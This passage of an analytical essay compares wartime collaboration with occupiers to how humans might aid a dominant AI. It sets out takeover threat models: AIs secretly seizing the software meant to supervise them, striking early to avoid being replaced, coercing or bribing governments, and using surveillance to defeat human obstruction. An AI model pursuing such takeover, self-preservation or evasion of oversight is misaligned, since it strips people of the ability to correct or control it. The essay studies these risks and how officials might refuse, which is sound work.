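De Haan recounts in *Failures and mistakes* that Dutch resisters divided people into *goed* and *fout*, right and wrong, during the war because they had to know whom to trust with secrets. The newspaper editor Henk van Randwijk called the distinction crude but defended the need for it. The Dutch dispute is about access to the archive of the purge, which covers some 425,000 suspects, most of whom never came before a court. Restrictions on the archive expired on 1 January 2025, and the National Archives put the names online. It had planned to publish the files too, but the data protection authority warned that this would break privacy law, since some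 suspects, witnesses and informers might still be alive. Readers could still see files in The Hague. Descendants of suspects disagreed about whether publication would end decades of family silence or stigmatize people on the basis of an accusation. Belgium has been more restrictive. Luyten and colleagues report that descendants there must justify their interest and do not always gain access. They argue for opening the archives because the files contradict so many legends.

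### Ukraine's Article 111-1

Ukraine passed its collaboration law while the occupation was still spreading. Parliament adopted Article 111-1 of the criminal code on 3 March 2022, a week after the invasion, and it took effect on 15 March. For later acts, Ukraine has therefore avoided the Danish problem of punishing people under a law that did not exist at the time. The article applies to Ukrainian citizens and sets out a scale of offences:

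| Conduct | Main penalty |
|---|---|
| Publicly denying the aggression or calling for support of Russia | Ban from certain posts for 10–15 years |
| Voluntarily taking a minor post in an occupation authority | Ban from certain posts for 10–15 years |
| Spreading propaganda in schools or introducing Russian education standards | Up to 3 years in prison |
| Giving material resources to Russian forces or doing business with the occupiers | A fine or 3–5 years in prison |
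| Voluntarily taking a post with managerial functions, or helping to run a referendum | 5–10 years in prison |
| Voluntarily joining the occupation's courts, police or armed groups | 12–15 years in prison |

Ukrainian prosecutors had opened more than 8,000 collaboration cases by the end of 2024. The United Nations human rights office has repeatedly criticised the collaboration law, mainly because it can apply to people who kept essential services running. Under the Fourth Geneva Convention, an occupier may require adults to work in public utilities, health care and food supply, but Ukrainian courts can treat some of this work as collaboration. In Lyman, a court sentenced a woman to five years because she kept handing out supplies under the Russians, having long been a volunteer representative for her street.

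Much depends on the word "voluntarily". A village head whom soldiers have beaten is clearly not a volunteer. It is less clear whether an electrician is one if he returns to work because his neighbours have no heating and he has no other income. The French courts of 1944 could ask whether someone had intended to help Germany. For several of the Ukrainian offences, taking the post is enough, without any such intention or proof of harm.

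Supporters of Ukraine's law reply that an occupation needs administrators as well as soldiers, and that people who ran sham referendums helped Russia claim the territory. That justifies the heavier penalties for managers and policemen. It is a weaker reason for prosecuting someone who repaired boilers, since residents needed heating no matter who governed them.

### Did the threat of punishment work?

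The threat of punishment did not always deter collaboration. A Belgian court condemned August Borms, a Flemish nationalist, to death for collaborating in the First World War. According to the encyclopaedia 1914-1918-online, voters later elected him to parliament, and after he collaborated again, a court condemned him a second time and the state executed him. His first sentence was probably a weak deterrent, since he was released and went on to win a seat in parliament. In Norway, Quisling's party kept growing for more than a year after the exiled government outlawed membership, though many recruits may not have known of the decree or believed it would ever matter.

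Deterrence seems more likely in Ukraine, where officials knew about the law at once and had a functioning government close by. But even the Kherson official who cited the law to his captors said it was only one of his reasons for refusing.

A threat that discourages people from joining can also keep those who have joined from leaving. In the earlier example, an official took the job if he thought the conqueror's chance of lasting was above 70 per cent. Suppose the government in exile announces a punishment of 100 for all who serve, even if they resign early. He will now join only if he puts the chance above 86 per cent. But once he has joined, he faces that punishment after liberation whether he resigns or not, and if he resigns he also loses his post and the conqueror's goodwill, so he will stay to the end even if he is sure the conqueror will lose.

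The Milice behaved much like this in 1944. Several thousand of its members retreated to Germany with their families, and some of the men ended the war in a French division of the Waffen-SS. After Pucheu's execution, they had little reason to think that changing sides would save them. Many were also convinced fascists, so fear of punishment only partly explains why they stayed with the Germans.

Forgiving everyone who leaves in time solves this problem but makes joining less risky, because an official can take the job and plan to resign once the occupier starts losing. It also rewards the people Elster worries about, who resist only to earn a pardon. A government at war might still accept that, since a police chief who changes sides for selfish reasons is as useful as one who repents, but the people he arrested may not accept it after the war.

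Ukraine faces the same choice over the territory Russia still holds. Teachers, clerks and doctors there have worked under occupation for years, and if they expect prison when Ukrainian troops return, they have a reason to hope the troops never come. Since 2024 Ukraine has let convicted collaborators go to Russia in exchange for Ukrainian captives. This brings the captives home, but it doesn't help people who worked under occupation and want to remain Ukrainian, such as a nurse in Melitopol.

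## Would a dominant AI need human officials, and what could it offer them?

Germany and Japan governed through local officials because they didn't have enough people of their own to run the countries they had occupied. Some researchers think a dominant AI could one day be in a similar position. A dominant AI would be an AI system, or a group of systems acting together, that human governments could no longer overrule by force. It could do mental work with as many copies of itself as its computers could run, but it might not have enough workers for physical tasks or enough people whom others were used to obeying.

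### Threats and offers

In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, the researcher Carl Shulman described in detail how an AI might recruit human help. He starts with AI systems that have aims of their own and have secretly gained control of the software meant to supervise them. They could wait while people who believe that all is well build automated factories and armies. Eventually the machines would disobey an order, and nobody could stop them. Officials would help the AI systems in this scenario too, but unknowingly, by approving budgets and signing contracts.

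The systems might also act early, before they had robots. Shulman thinks some might do so to avoid being discovered or replaced by a newer generation. An essay on the website LessWrong, *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors*, adds that an AI might strike early to stop a rival AI from seizing the same data centres first. An AI that acted this early would need people to work with it knowingly, and this is the case that resembles wartime collaboration.

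The AI Shulman describes would combine threats with offers. It could threaten a country with destruction and a leader with death. It could also offer advanced technology to countries that had fallen behind, in return for workers, server farms and factories under its control. A government could verify some of this technology immediately, but it would have to trust any promise the AI made to treat people well later.

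Patel hoped that no government would be stupid enough to help an AI build a robot army. Shulman replied that the AI could tell each government that another would accept if it refused. Suppose two countries have fallen behind. If both refuse, neither gains or loses. If only one accepts, it gains 10 and the other loses 20. If both accept, the AI grows strong enough to dominate them and each loses 10. Each country does better by accepting, whatever the other does, so both accept and both lose. (The numbers are invented. If each government believed that a single acceptance would put the AI in charge of everyone, it would have no reason to accept. The offer works best on governments that fear their rivals more than they fear the AI.)

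The wartime record suggests that an AI's offers would matter more to individual leaders than its threats. A threat could force a leader to sign, as it did Hácha, but threats rarely explained years of service. Shulman doesn't think any one of these tools would be decisive, and he notes that people resist persuasion fairly well. He also argues that an AI would need fewer allies if it could make each of them stronger. In the American invasions of Iraq, he says, Iraq's losses were about 100 times America's, largely because American weapons were better aimed. One well-equipped faction might therefore be enough, and the AI might have little use for a second government that offered its services.

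### The Spaniards' allies in Mexico

Shulman's historical precedent is the Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire. Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts about AI, had made the comparison at length three years earlier in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020). He points out that Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men and faced an empire of several million people. When Cortés attacked its capital, Tenochtitlan, in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, so at most one soldier in eighty was Spanish.

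In a talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo argued that an AI could take over without first being stronger than the rest of the world combined. He described conquest as largely diplomatic. A conqueror wins a battle, gains allies because he now looks like a winner, and uses them in the next battle. Applied to AI, this suggests a war between people with AI advisers and people without them, in which the side with advisers wins but the advisers have somehow become the rulers by then.

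Cortés's most important allies were the Tlaxcalans, a confederation of four small states east of Tenochtitlan. They had held out against the Aztecs for decades, and according to a student thesis, Ocon's *La República de Los Indios*, an Aztec blockade had recently cut off their salt. When Cortés's envoys arrived in August 1519, one party in the ruling council wanted to fight him and another wanted an alliance. The council decided to offer him friendship but attack him anyway, and to blame the attack on somebody else if it failed. The Tlaxcalans joined Cortés after the attack failed.

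The Tlaxcalans brought tens of thousands of experienced warriors to their alliance with the Spaniards, along with knowledge of the country and of how its armies fought, food, and a safe place to stay, according to the archaeologist David Carballo in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press). The Spaniards badly needed that refuge in the summer of 1520, after fleeing Tenochtitlan with heavy losses. Tlaxcalans later fought in Spanish wars from Central America to what is now the southwestern United States.

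#### What the Tlaxcalans received

In return, the Spanish crown gave Tlaxcala the title of city in 1535 and granted it many privileges over the century. The Tlaxcalans had asked for nearly all of them. They sent the king petitions and a painted history of the conquest. Both stressed their services and seem to have left out their battles against Cortés.

The historian Charles Gibson found in *Significación de la historia tlaxcalteca en el siglo XVI* (1954) that many of these grants were purely honorary and that the Spaniards ignored others or soon stopped observing them. The crown exempted the Tlaxcalans from tribute, but they paid it year after year from 1521. It also excused them from labour drafts outside their province, but they still had to help build the cathedral at Puebla.

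Even so, the Tlaxcalan nobles did fairly well for a generation. Around 1550 there were still many Tlaxcalans and few Spaniards, and the native council was strong enough to defend the province's independence. Gibson had the impression that the nobles sometimes exploited the Spaniards, though he did not say the same of the commoners.

By the end of the century, epidemics had killed much of the native population, and more Spaniards and people of mixed descent had moved in. Settlers obtained land despite royal orders, and their cattle damaged the crops. Commoners could no longer pay their nobles, and the nobles could not pay the king, whose demands had risen. Members of the native government went to prison, and for many months the government did nothing. By the early seventeenth century, the governors were of mixed descent and often not from Tlaxcala.

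Ocon takes a more favourable view, arguing that the Tlaxcalans preserved real autonomy through constant negotiation. Ocon's account ends in 1558, before the decline that Gibson describes, so the two conflict less than they seem to. Both fit the wider pattern in Gibson's *The Aztec Aristocracy in Colonial Mexico* (1960). At first the Spaniards considered native nobles' cooperation essential. The nobles collected tribute, supplied workers and organised church building. As the century went on, the Spaniards relied less on them and more on direct control or on hirelings without noble rank. In 1570 a group of nobles complained to Philip II that his decrees favoured them "but they are not obeyed here".

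#### Does the comparison hold?

Carballo cites the historian Matthew Restall, who calls the story that 500 Spaniards toppled an empire a myth of the conquest. Mesoamericans did most of the fighting, for their own reasons. This weakens Kokotajlo's claim that a tiny force conquered Mexico, since the force was not tiny by the end, but it supports Shulman's claim that local factions can largely bring about their own subjugation. Kokotajlo wrote that he was no historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI, but he stood by his argument after reading three books on the subject.

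Readers also told Kokotajlo that disease had beaten the Aztecs. He answered that the Portuguese had seized ports around the Indian Ocean in the same years with local allies but without an epidemic. When he checked a history of the conquest for *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, he found that the disease had ravaged Tlaxcala as well. That supports his case on the conquest, but disease also explains much of what happened to the Tlaxcalans afterwards. In his summary, Kokotajlo says that the Spaniards betrayed their allies. Gibson describes a slower process in which settlers ignored the promises, the crown failed to enforce them, and the population that had made Tlaxcala valuable died. The LessWrong essay goes too far in the other direction when it says the Spaniards gave their allies substantial long-term benefits. That claim is hard to reconcile with the tribute and the labour drafts,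 at least for the commoners.

Carballo adds that the two sides understood alliance differently. A dominant Mesoamerican city taxed its subjects but mostly left their politics and religion alone. The Tlaxcalans could reasonably expect the same from Cortés, but Spain was building an empire that ruled directly. The Tlaxcalans judged Spain by the powers they already knew, and people dealing with an AI would have even less experience to draw on.

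The comparison may be too hopeful in one respect. The Spaniards replaced native middlemen, but they never stopped needing native workers and taxpayers. Patel pointed out that a conqueror has a reason to preserve a population that makes the territory valuable. An AI with enough machines might not have that reason.

### Rulers who need nobody

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, covers this later stage. It deals mainly with people who might use AI to seize power, such as heads of state, generals and AI company leaders. Even dictators have always depended on soldiers, civil servants and workers, some of whom refuse illegal or unethical orders. AI systems loyal to one person could take over their jobs and carry out those orders.

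Strikes and civil disobedience might then fail too, because the ruler could replace the strikers. Quisling could not replace Norway's teachers, but a ruler with capable AI could make as many copies of one obedient AI teacher as he needed. The report also warns the ruler's supporters that he could replace them once in power.

This depends on AI far more capable than the systems of early 2025, and the three researchers don't expect full automation to happen overnight. But a coup would not require full automation, since a few battalions have been enough in the past when other forces did not intervene. The researchers also mention a case close to Shulman's, in which someone stages a coup with AI systems that only appear loyal. The coup leader would hold power until the systems took it for themselves, and so would have collaborated with them unknowingly.

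### How long would people be needed?

The AI that Shulman describes needs human allies, while the ruler that Forethought describes does not. These accounts can both be right if they apply to different periods. Much then depends on how many years separate those periods and what people would still be doing during those years.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, has tried to estimate when that period will end. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), published in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she asks when AI systems could keep making copies of themselves even if every human died. They would need robots to run the power stations, mines and chip factories. She thinks AI systems could reach this point within five years and probably will within ten. But they might take control of the world well before then, while still depending on people for important physical work.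 They might also manipulate or coerce some people into building what they lack, as the AI does in the scenario *AI 2027*.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee expects self-sufficient AI to take much longer. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, his 2026 debate with Cotra, he put the chance of it arriving within twenty years below 10 per cent, and his middle estimate was fifty years. Manufacturers already produce thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but these are not yet very useful. Cotra thinks the main problem is their software, which is improving quickly, while Lee thinks it is their hardware. Human hands are hard to match, and a robot that needs to go back to the factory every week is not economical. He expects it to take another ten to twenty years to get from a good prototype to hundreds of millions of cheap, durable machines.

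Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people currently keep the world's AI systems running. Lee can imagine an AI making all of a society's important decisions while people wearing cameras and earpieces do exactly what it tells them. He thinks this would be possible at least a decade before robots could do everything, and that it would also take tens of millions of people. He hopes they would refuse. If they did, the AI would need someone to make them work, as Laval's government did for Germany and the nobles of Mexico did for Spain.

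The first three rows of the table draw on this debate. The other three are extrapolations, mainly from the occupations of the 1940s.

| Function | What people would still do | What could end the need |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Build and maintain power stations and lines | Robots that can handle unfamiliar faults |
| Chips | Adjust and fix machines, using knowledge nobody has written down | AI trained on that knowledge, or able to learn by trial and error |
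| Repair | Odd jobs in mines, in crawl spaces and up poles | Cheap, durable robots almost everywhere |
| Administration | Keep registers, assess taxes, allocate supplies | Software, with few or no robots |
| Policing | Arrest and guard people | Automated surveillance, then robots |
| Legitimacy | Give orders that others are used to obeying | A ruler that no longer needs willing obedience |

By this reasoning, an AI would stop needing many officials before it stopped needing electricians. It could know the law, the language and the files as well as any French tax inspector did, without needing robots. The disagreement about robot hands therefore matters less for running a ministry than for running a power station.

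An AI would probably need human police for longer than it needed clerks. American forces in Afghanistan could not suppress insurgents, but Shulman thinks an AI would be good at it because it could watch people through billions of phones. Humans would still have to make the arrests until machines could.

Human officials might stay useful longest as familiar faces. An AI might keep a president for the reason Hitler kept Pétain, to make its demands easier to accept. It could write the president's speeches, but it could not have won the election. This usefulness still depends on the other kinds, because a ruler cares about willing obedience mostly because it needs people to work, pay taxes or refrain from sabotage. If machines did the work and guarded themselves, the president's support would be worth much less to the AI.

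A later post in Planned Obsolescence describes three stages in the automation of an industry. At "adequacy", machines can just about keep the industry going without people. At "parity", losing the machines would do more damage than losing the people. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left. Farming has not reached even adequacy, because without farmers there would be no harvest, although yields would probably also fall by well over 90 per cent without machines. Cotra applies the stages mainly to AI research and to the production of chips and power, but they also apply to a mass resignation of officials. Before adequacy, a resignation would stop the government's work. Between adequacy and supremacy it would only slow that work, and at supremacy the ruler would benefit from it.

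### Bargaining with an expiry date

In the earlier example of indirect rule, officials who cost 10 to supervise could withhold up to 50 of the province's 100, because governing without them would cost 60. If automation makes it cheaper to govern without them, that limit falls.

| Cost of governing without officials | What the ruler then keeps | Most that officials could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 50 |
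| 40 | 60 | 30 |
| 20 | 80 | 10 |
| 10 | 90 | 0 |
| 5 | 95 | Nothing; the ruler gains by dismissing them |

Governing France without Vichy became harder for Germany as the war drew its troops elsewhere. This gave Vichy's ministers more leverage, though they used it badly. Officials under an AI would instead lose leverage every year.

Officials also have less leverage when the ruler expects to need them for less time. Suppose they withhold 20, so their resignation would cost the ruler 30 a year. A conqueror who expects to need them for ten years stands to lose 300. An AI that expects to be able to govern without them at a cost of 10 in two years stands to lose only 60, and after that it would be better off if they left. It could refuse their demands and risk their resignation, and a threat to resign in the final month would give them almost no leverage.

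The officials would also be helping to make themselves unnecessary. The weapons that French workers made in German factories could not do a prefect's job, but if a minister found land and labour for a robot factory, each shipment of robots would shorten the time he was needed. Leaving office might meanwhile become less attractive. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that human wages would crash if AI workers multiplied much faster than factories, roads and other capital, because each additional worker would add little. A minister who expected that would have no ordinary career to fall back on, so he would put up with more to keep his post.

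At first, though, people would hold a stronger position than Vichy ever did. Germany had an army in France, but an AI without robots would have no soldiers and would depend on large server farms that governments could find and shut down. Shulman thinks AI systems would be most vulnerable at this stage, although threats of destruction might make governments hesitate to act.

Governments would have that strength only when acting together, so no single official or country could bargain with it. It would also weaken as the AI needed fewer people. Cotra worries about the point at which an AI would need only a few thousand or a few hundred people, because it could then rely on defectors or people it had coerced. At that stage, a person with a rare skill might still be able to demand a lot for their help, but an ordinary official could not, because any of a million others could replace them.

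Officials who understood their position would ask for as much as possible in advance. An AI could hand over technology immediately, but it could only promise to protect them in old age, when they would have nothing left to withhold if it broke its word. The Tlaxcalans likewise had nothing to withhold once Spain could manage without them. The Newberry Library's *The Persistence of Nahua Culture* describes how they kept reminding the crown of their services to Cortés for centuries, and the library holds a collection of their royal privileges dated 1732–1808.

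## Would officials accept?

If a dominant AI asked an official for help, the official would have the same motives as a French prefect in 1940. But the prefect could hope that Germany would lose and could work slowly without anyone noticing, while the official might not be able to do either.

### Serving with no liberation in sight

In the earlier decision model, an official served a conqueror if he thought its rule had a more than 70 per cent chance of lasting. If the conqueror is a dominant AI, human governments could not overrule it by force, so suppose the official puts that chance at 100 per cent. He then expects that nobody will free the country or put him on trial. He gains 10 by serving and loses 5 by refusing, so serving leaves him 15 better off, and the punishment for collaborating no longer affects his choice, however severe it is.

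He would then refuse only if he objected to the work itself, and if that objection mattered more to him than the 15. In the 1940s, an official who had no objection to serving could still be better off refusing if he was unsure that Germany would win. Some of the people who refused after 1942 did so because they expected Germany to lose, so the wartime record may overstate how often officials would refuse an AI.

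Real officials would rarely be so certain. The AI that Shulman describes would need their help most before it had robots, when governments might still be able to shut it down and prosecute the officials who had helped it.

### Promises nobody can enforce

The reward of 10 also depends on the AI paying it. Let *t* be the probability that the AI keeps its promise, and suppose that if it breaks it, the official loses his post and protection, which costs him 20. With no liberation in prospect, he can expect:

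serving: 10*t* − 20(1 − *t*) = 30*t* − 20

refusing: −5

Serving is the better choice if *t* is above 0.5.

The philosopher Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, explains why *t* might be low. He uses a model from international relations in which two sides divide a pot of resources. War would destroy part of the pot, so there is always some division that both sides would prefer to fighting. They may still fight if they disagree about who would win, or if one side can't trust the other to keep the bargain. Trust is especially hard when one side is growing stronger, because that side can demand better terms later.

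Suppose the pot is worth 100 a year for two years. A war would reduce it to 80 in both years, and the winner would keep it all. The AI has a 10 per cent chance of winning this year and a 90 per cent chance next year. If people fight now, they can expect 90 per cent of 80, or 72, in each year, which makes 144. The best bargain they could possibly get is the whole 100 this year and 28 next year, because by then the AI could expect 72 from fighting and would accept no less. That makes 128, so people do better to fight at once. (The numbers are invented, and a smaller shift in power would leave room for a deal.)

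Goldstein expects large shifts in power because AI systems improve fairly predictably with more data and computing power, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AI increasingly helps to improve AI. He thinks bargains over an off-switch would be particularly hard to reach, because the bargain itself would change which side was stronger. An official could easily face this problem. For example, if an AI asked a minister for control of the data centre it ran on, a minister who agreed would give up the only means of making the AI keep its word.

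Goldstein limits his argument to AI systems with roughly human levels of power. He writes that bargaining models don't apply to a far stronger AI, just as they don't apply to people who step on anthills. This limit matters less here because an AI that strong would probably have no use for officials. He also acknowledges that a rising power has less reason to change the terms when both sides profit from trade. An AI that still needed to recruit more people would also have a reason to treat its first helpers well.

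An official might serve the AI even if he distrusts it. If he expects it to treat everyone equally badly in the end, whether or not they served it, his later loss is the same either way, and he is still 15 better off if he serves in the meantime. The AI's bad faith deters him only if its helpers end up worse off than other people, or if his own refusal could change the outcome.

Officials could change the outcome by refusing together. Suppose the AI's eventual rule would leave each of them worse off by 100, and the chance of it would fall from 90 per cent to 40 per cent if the whole service refused. Each official would then gain 50 on average from a joint refusal, much more than the 15 he would give up. If he refused alone, he would still give up the 15 but gain almost nothing.

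Goldstein proposes capping improvements in AI capabilities, partly so that people and AI systems could trust each other to keep bargains. The cap might well prevent a war, but it would also make an AI's offer to a single official more believable.

### Who would want an AI to win?

Some prominent people already say they would welcome AI replacing humanity. Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, quote a talk in Shanghai by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton predicted that AIs would displace people from existence and said of this succession, "I think we should not resist it." He asked why anyone would want to keep more intelligent beings subservient. The paper also cites an account of an argument with Elon Musk in which Google co-founder Larry Page called the rise of machines that surpass people simply the next stage of evolution.

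Park and Tegmark, both physicists at MIT, call Sutton a particularly egregious example of an "AI collaborationist". They complain that a company offered him a partnership when people should have shunned him. His standing has not suffered since. In March 2025 he shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for his technical work.

They define a collaborationist as someone who belongs to the threatened side but expects to gain personally if the other side wins. They also apply the term to specialists who earn up to $900,000 a year automating other people's jobs. The term therefore covers very different people. Sutton hardly fits the definition, because he expects AIs to displace humanity from existence, which is not a personal gain. He is closer to what Hoffmann called ideological collaboration. The specialists do gain personally, but they have no conqueror to serve, and many of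 them presumably think their work will benefit people in general. A moral argument about the value of machine minds might persuade Sutton, but it would not persuade someone who simply wants the salary.

Few officials are likely to share Sutton's view, just as few people in France or Norway supported the fascist parties. Quisling failed because he needed thousands of teachers to obey him, but an AI might need only a handful of believers if one of them ran a data centre or guarded a weapons store.

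Other people might help an AI because they were attached to it, whatever its goals. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored it for paying subscribers within days. Some described losing a friend. These users only complained, and the model had not asked them to. Still, they were loyal to a particular AI rather than to a cause, a little like the Verdun veterans who were loyal to Pétain, their former commander. A minister who had relied on the same AI adviser for ten years might find it hard to believe a warning about it.

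A third group might side with an AI because they hated their own rulers. Aung San took Japanese weapons to fight Britain, and a dissident in a dictatorship could likewise ask what he owed a state that an AI was about to overthrow. His answer should depend on what would replace that state. Japan soon disappointed the Burmese, who could change sides only because Britain was returning.

### Could officials still obstruct orders?

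Many wartime officials accepted their posts but did not serve properly. They lost files, undercounted harvests or warned people before a round-up. They could do this because the conqueror had too few staff to check.

Suppose obstructing an order is worth 15 to an official's conscience, and he loses 40 if the ruler catches him. He will obstruct as long as the chance of getting caught is below 37.5 per cent. An occupier with a few inspectors might catch one in ten officials who obstruct. An AI that read every file and compared the results of every office might catch six in ten, and the same official would then obey.

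Forethought describes the danger of rulers no longer needing people who can refuse an order, and surveillance would add to that danger. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI makes it easier both to replace people and to watch those who remain.

Better surveillance would also make threats more effective. The ruler in Padró i Miquel and Yared's model cannot tell bad luck from lack of effort, so he may punish officials who obeyed. An AI that could tell the difference would punish only the disobedient, which would make obedience safer and give officials more reason to choose it.

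But surveillance would also undermine the main excuse for staying in office, the replacement argument, which works only if an official reduces the harm by staying. If the AI finds and corrects every lost file, his staying doesn't reduce the harm, and a successor would do no worse. Some people who would have stayed to obstruct might then resign openly. How often that happened would depend on what the AI did to people who resigned.

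Even constant surveillance records what an official does, not everything he knows. A village head who knows which family is hiding someone can keep quiet, and his silence looks the same as ignorance. This protection would shrink as the AI collected more data from the neighbours' telephones and purchases, until the village head knew little that the data didn't reveal.

### What if nobody notices a conquest?

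Officials can refuse an AI only if they realise they have a choice. Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario in which they might never realise this. AI gradually replaces human work and judgment in the economy, culture and government, without any AI being hostile or anyone planning it. Each step weakens formal controls such as voting, as well as the influence people have simply because institutions cannot run without them. Humans could remain sovereign on paper but have little say in practice.

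Officials could come to defer to an AI system through ordinary caution. Suppose an official suspects that the system's recommendation is wrong. If he overrides it, he gains 2 points of credit if he is right, but takes all the blame and loses 10 if he is wrong. If he follows a bad recommendation, he loses only 1, because everyone else relied on the system too. On these invented figures, he should override the recommendation only when he is more than about 77 per cent sure that it is wrong, so he will follow it even if he is 70 per cent sure. After some years, his department may no longer employ anyone who could check the system's recommendations.

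The wartime clerk and the official who relies on a procurement system both go wrong by small steps. But the clerk knew he was working under German occupation, so he could ask himself whether an order helped the enemy. The official has no enemy to consider, so he would probably not think of resigning.

People already do physical work at an AI's request without much thought. In Anthropic's Project Vend in 2025, a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's office, and staff from Andon Labs, an AI safety company, restocked the shelves when it asked them to. They had agreed to the test, and Anthropic could stop it at any time, so their help is not evidence of whether they would serve an AI against other people. But it suggests that working for an AI can feel much like any other job.

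One weakness of the gradual argument is that people who keep formal authority can sometimes use it again. King Haakon had no power over occupied Norway in 1940, yet his refusal to cooperate denied Germany a lawful Norwegian government. A parliament that had deferred to AI systems for years could likewise vote to stop, but the vote would be effective only if ministries could still work without the systems.

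#### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his cabinet responsible for overseeing public contracts. Diella had started as a chatbot that January. According to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025), Rama promised that it would be immune to bribes and intimidation and would make tenders "100 percent free from corruption". DW reported that the government had given no details of Diella's training data, code or human supervision since presenting it as a minister. The legal expert Sokol Hazizaj told DW that an algorithm cannot be accountable to citizens as a minister is.

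Diella seems to have gained little real power. Almost a year later, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported that Diella would "eventually" help to monitor state purchases and evaluate tenders, but that the government had not fully explained how. Prosecutors were investigating the agency that built it over claims that senior officials had rigged tenders for a criminal group, though those tenders did not include Diella's development. In 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, Diella presents a reform of centralised purchasing by video message, a task that a human minister could also have done.

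In *Albania's AI Turn*, Hasanaliaj (2026) asks who is in charge when algorithms shape decisions. In Diella's case, it still appears to be the prime minister. Pétain was a familiar face for German demands, while Diella is an artificial face for decisions made by Albanian politicians. The case is therefore poor evidence that governments are surrendering power to AI. It better supports the claim that a leader will give an AI a title before it can do the job if voters distrust human officials enough.

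On 8 October 2026, Albania's Constitutional Court rejected by a majority a request from 39 opposition members of parliament to annul the parts of the presidential decrees that concerned Diella. According to Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026), the court held that using AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers, responsibilities or accountability. But it found that the members had no standing to bring the case and that the disputed provisions had no independent constitutional effect. Koha Jonë's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e 39 deputetëve të PD për ministren virtuale* (2026) adds that the court reasoned that the decrees had not created a new ministry.

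An Albanian civil servant could cite this ruling to refuse an order that came from Diella alone. The ruling would not help if a human minister signed whatever the system recommended, because the order would then come from the minister.

### What would make refusal likelier?

An AI that still had to hide would take a risk with every official it approached, because any of them could expose it. If each official has a 10 per cent chance of reporting the approach, an AI that contacts twenty has only a 12 per cent chance of staying hidden. Governments could make reports more likely by protecting and rewarding people who came forward. Park and Tegmark recommend legal advice and other practical support for whistleblowers inside AI companies, and the same help could go to civil servants. However, an AI could choose the people least likely to talk, or pose as a consultant or foreign investor so that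 officials didn't know there was anything to report.

#### Written instructions

The Dutch *Aanwijzingen* left civil servants to judge for themselves when their work no longer served the population. Instructions about AI could instead forbid officials to take particular actions, such as giving an AI system command of the police or control of the equipment that can switch it off. An official could follow such a rule without first deciding who was really governing the country.

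But the Dutch instructions applied once an enemy had overrun the country, and a gradual loss of control would have no equivalent moment. Governments would also want exceptions whenever an AI system worked faster than people, and after enough exceptions the rule would protect very little. They could instead require each ministry to work without its AI systems for a week every year, to test whether it still could. Few ministers would welcome the disruption, which would be greatest in the ministries that most needed the test.

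#### A lawful authority out of reach

Governments in exile gave officials at home someone else to obey. They also gave these officials a reason to think the occupation might end, which matters a great deal in the decision model. These governments could operate from London because Germany had failed to invade Britain.

It is hard to think of a place that would be equally safe from a dominant AI. Even if one country stayed outside its control, officials elsewhere might not trust messages from a president exiled there, since an AI could imitate the president's face and voice. Governments could prepare secret codes on paper so officials could recognise genuine orders, but this would not keep the president safe. Perhaps only another AI could shelter an exiled government. Officials deciding whether to obey that government would then be choosing between two AI systems, much as Burmese politicians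 had to choose between two empires.

#### Collective refusal

Park and Tegmark model a conflict between people who want to stop AI from replacing humans and people who want no such limits. The two movements fight a series of battles, and each movement may be split into parts. If the first has *m* parts, the second has *n* parts, and the second is *s* times as strong overall, the first movement's chance of winning is:

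*q* = (1 − *x*^*m*) ÷ (1 − *x*^(*m* + *n*)), where *x* = *sm* ÷ *n* (and *x* is not 1)

The table shows the results when the second movement is four times as strong.

| Parts in the first movement | Chance of winning if the opponent has ten parts | Chance of winning if the opponent acts as one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 20% |
| 2 | 39% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 5% |

Unity helps in both columns, but most when the opponent is divided. The opponents Park and Tegmark have in mind are mostly companies and their supporters, who compete with one another. Copies of a single AI might work together much more closely, so the last column may be a better guide to a dominant AI. Oddly, a movement in five parts does better in the model against a united opponent than against a divided one, because it then needs only one lucky victory instead of ten, so the exact percentages should not carry much weight.

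The model is more useful for explaining why people stay out. Joining a united movement requires a sacrifice, and each member weighs it against the value he places on victory, multiplied by how much unity raises the chance of winning. Suppose he values victory at ten times the sacrifice. If unity raises the chance from 39 to 60 per cent, the expected benefit of joining is about twice the sacrifice. If he thinks unity would raise it only from 1 to 3 per cent, the expected benefit is a fifth of the sacrifice, so he stays out. Park and Tegmark call such people defeatists. Russian officers in Ukraine tried to create defeatists by telling mayors that Russia was there forever.

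Park and Tegmark assume that a single member can veto greater unity. Real movements can succeed without every member. The Norwegian teachers defeated Quisling although up to a third of them had not joined the refusal. But the teachers organised in secret, and an AI that watched everyone's movements and messages would probably have found the organisers before the refusal began. Officials would therefore have to agree on a refusal before anyone was watching them so closely and while the government still needed them.

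#### Public commitments

In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. A public commitment like this could help officials refuse together, because they would know that their colleagues had heard the same promise. A government would also find it embarrassing to abandon the commitment.

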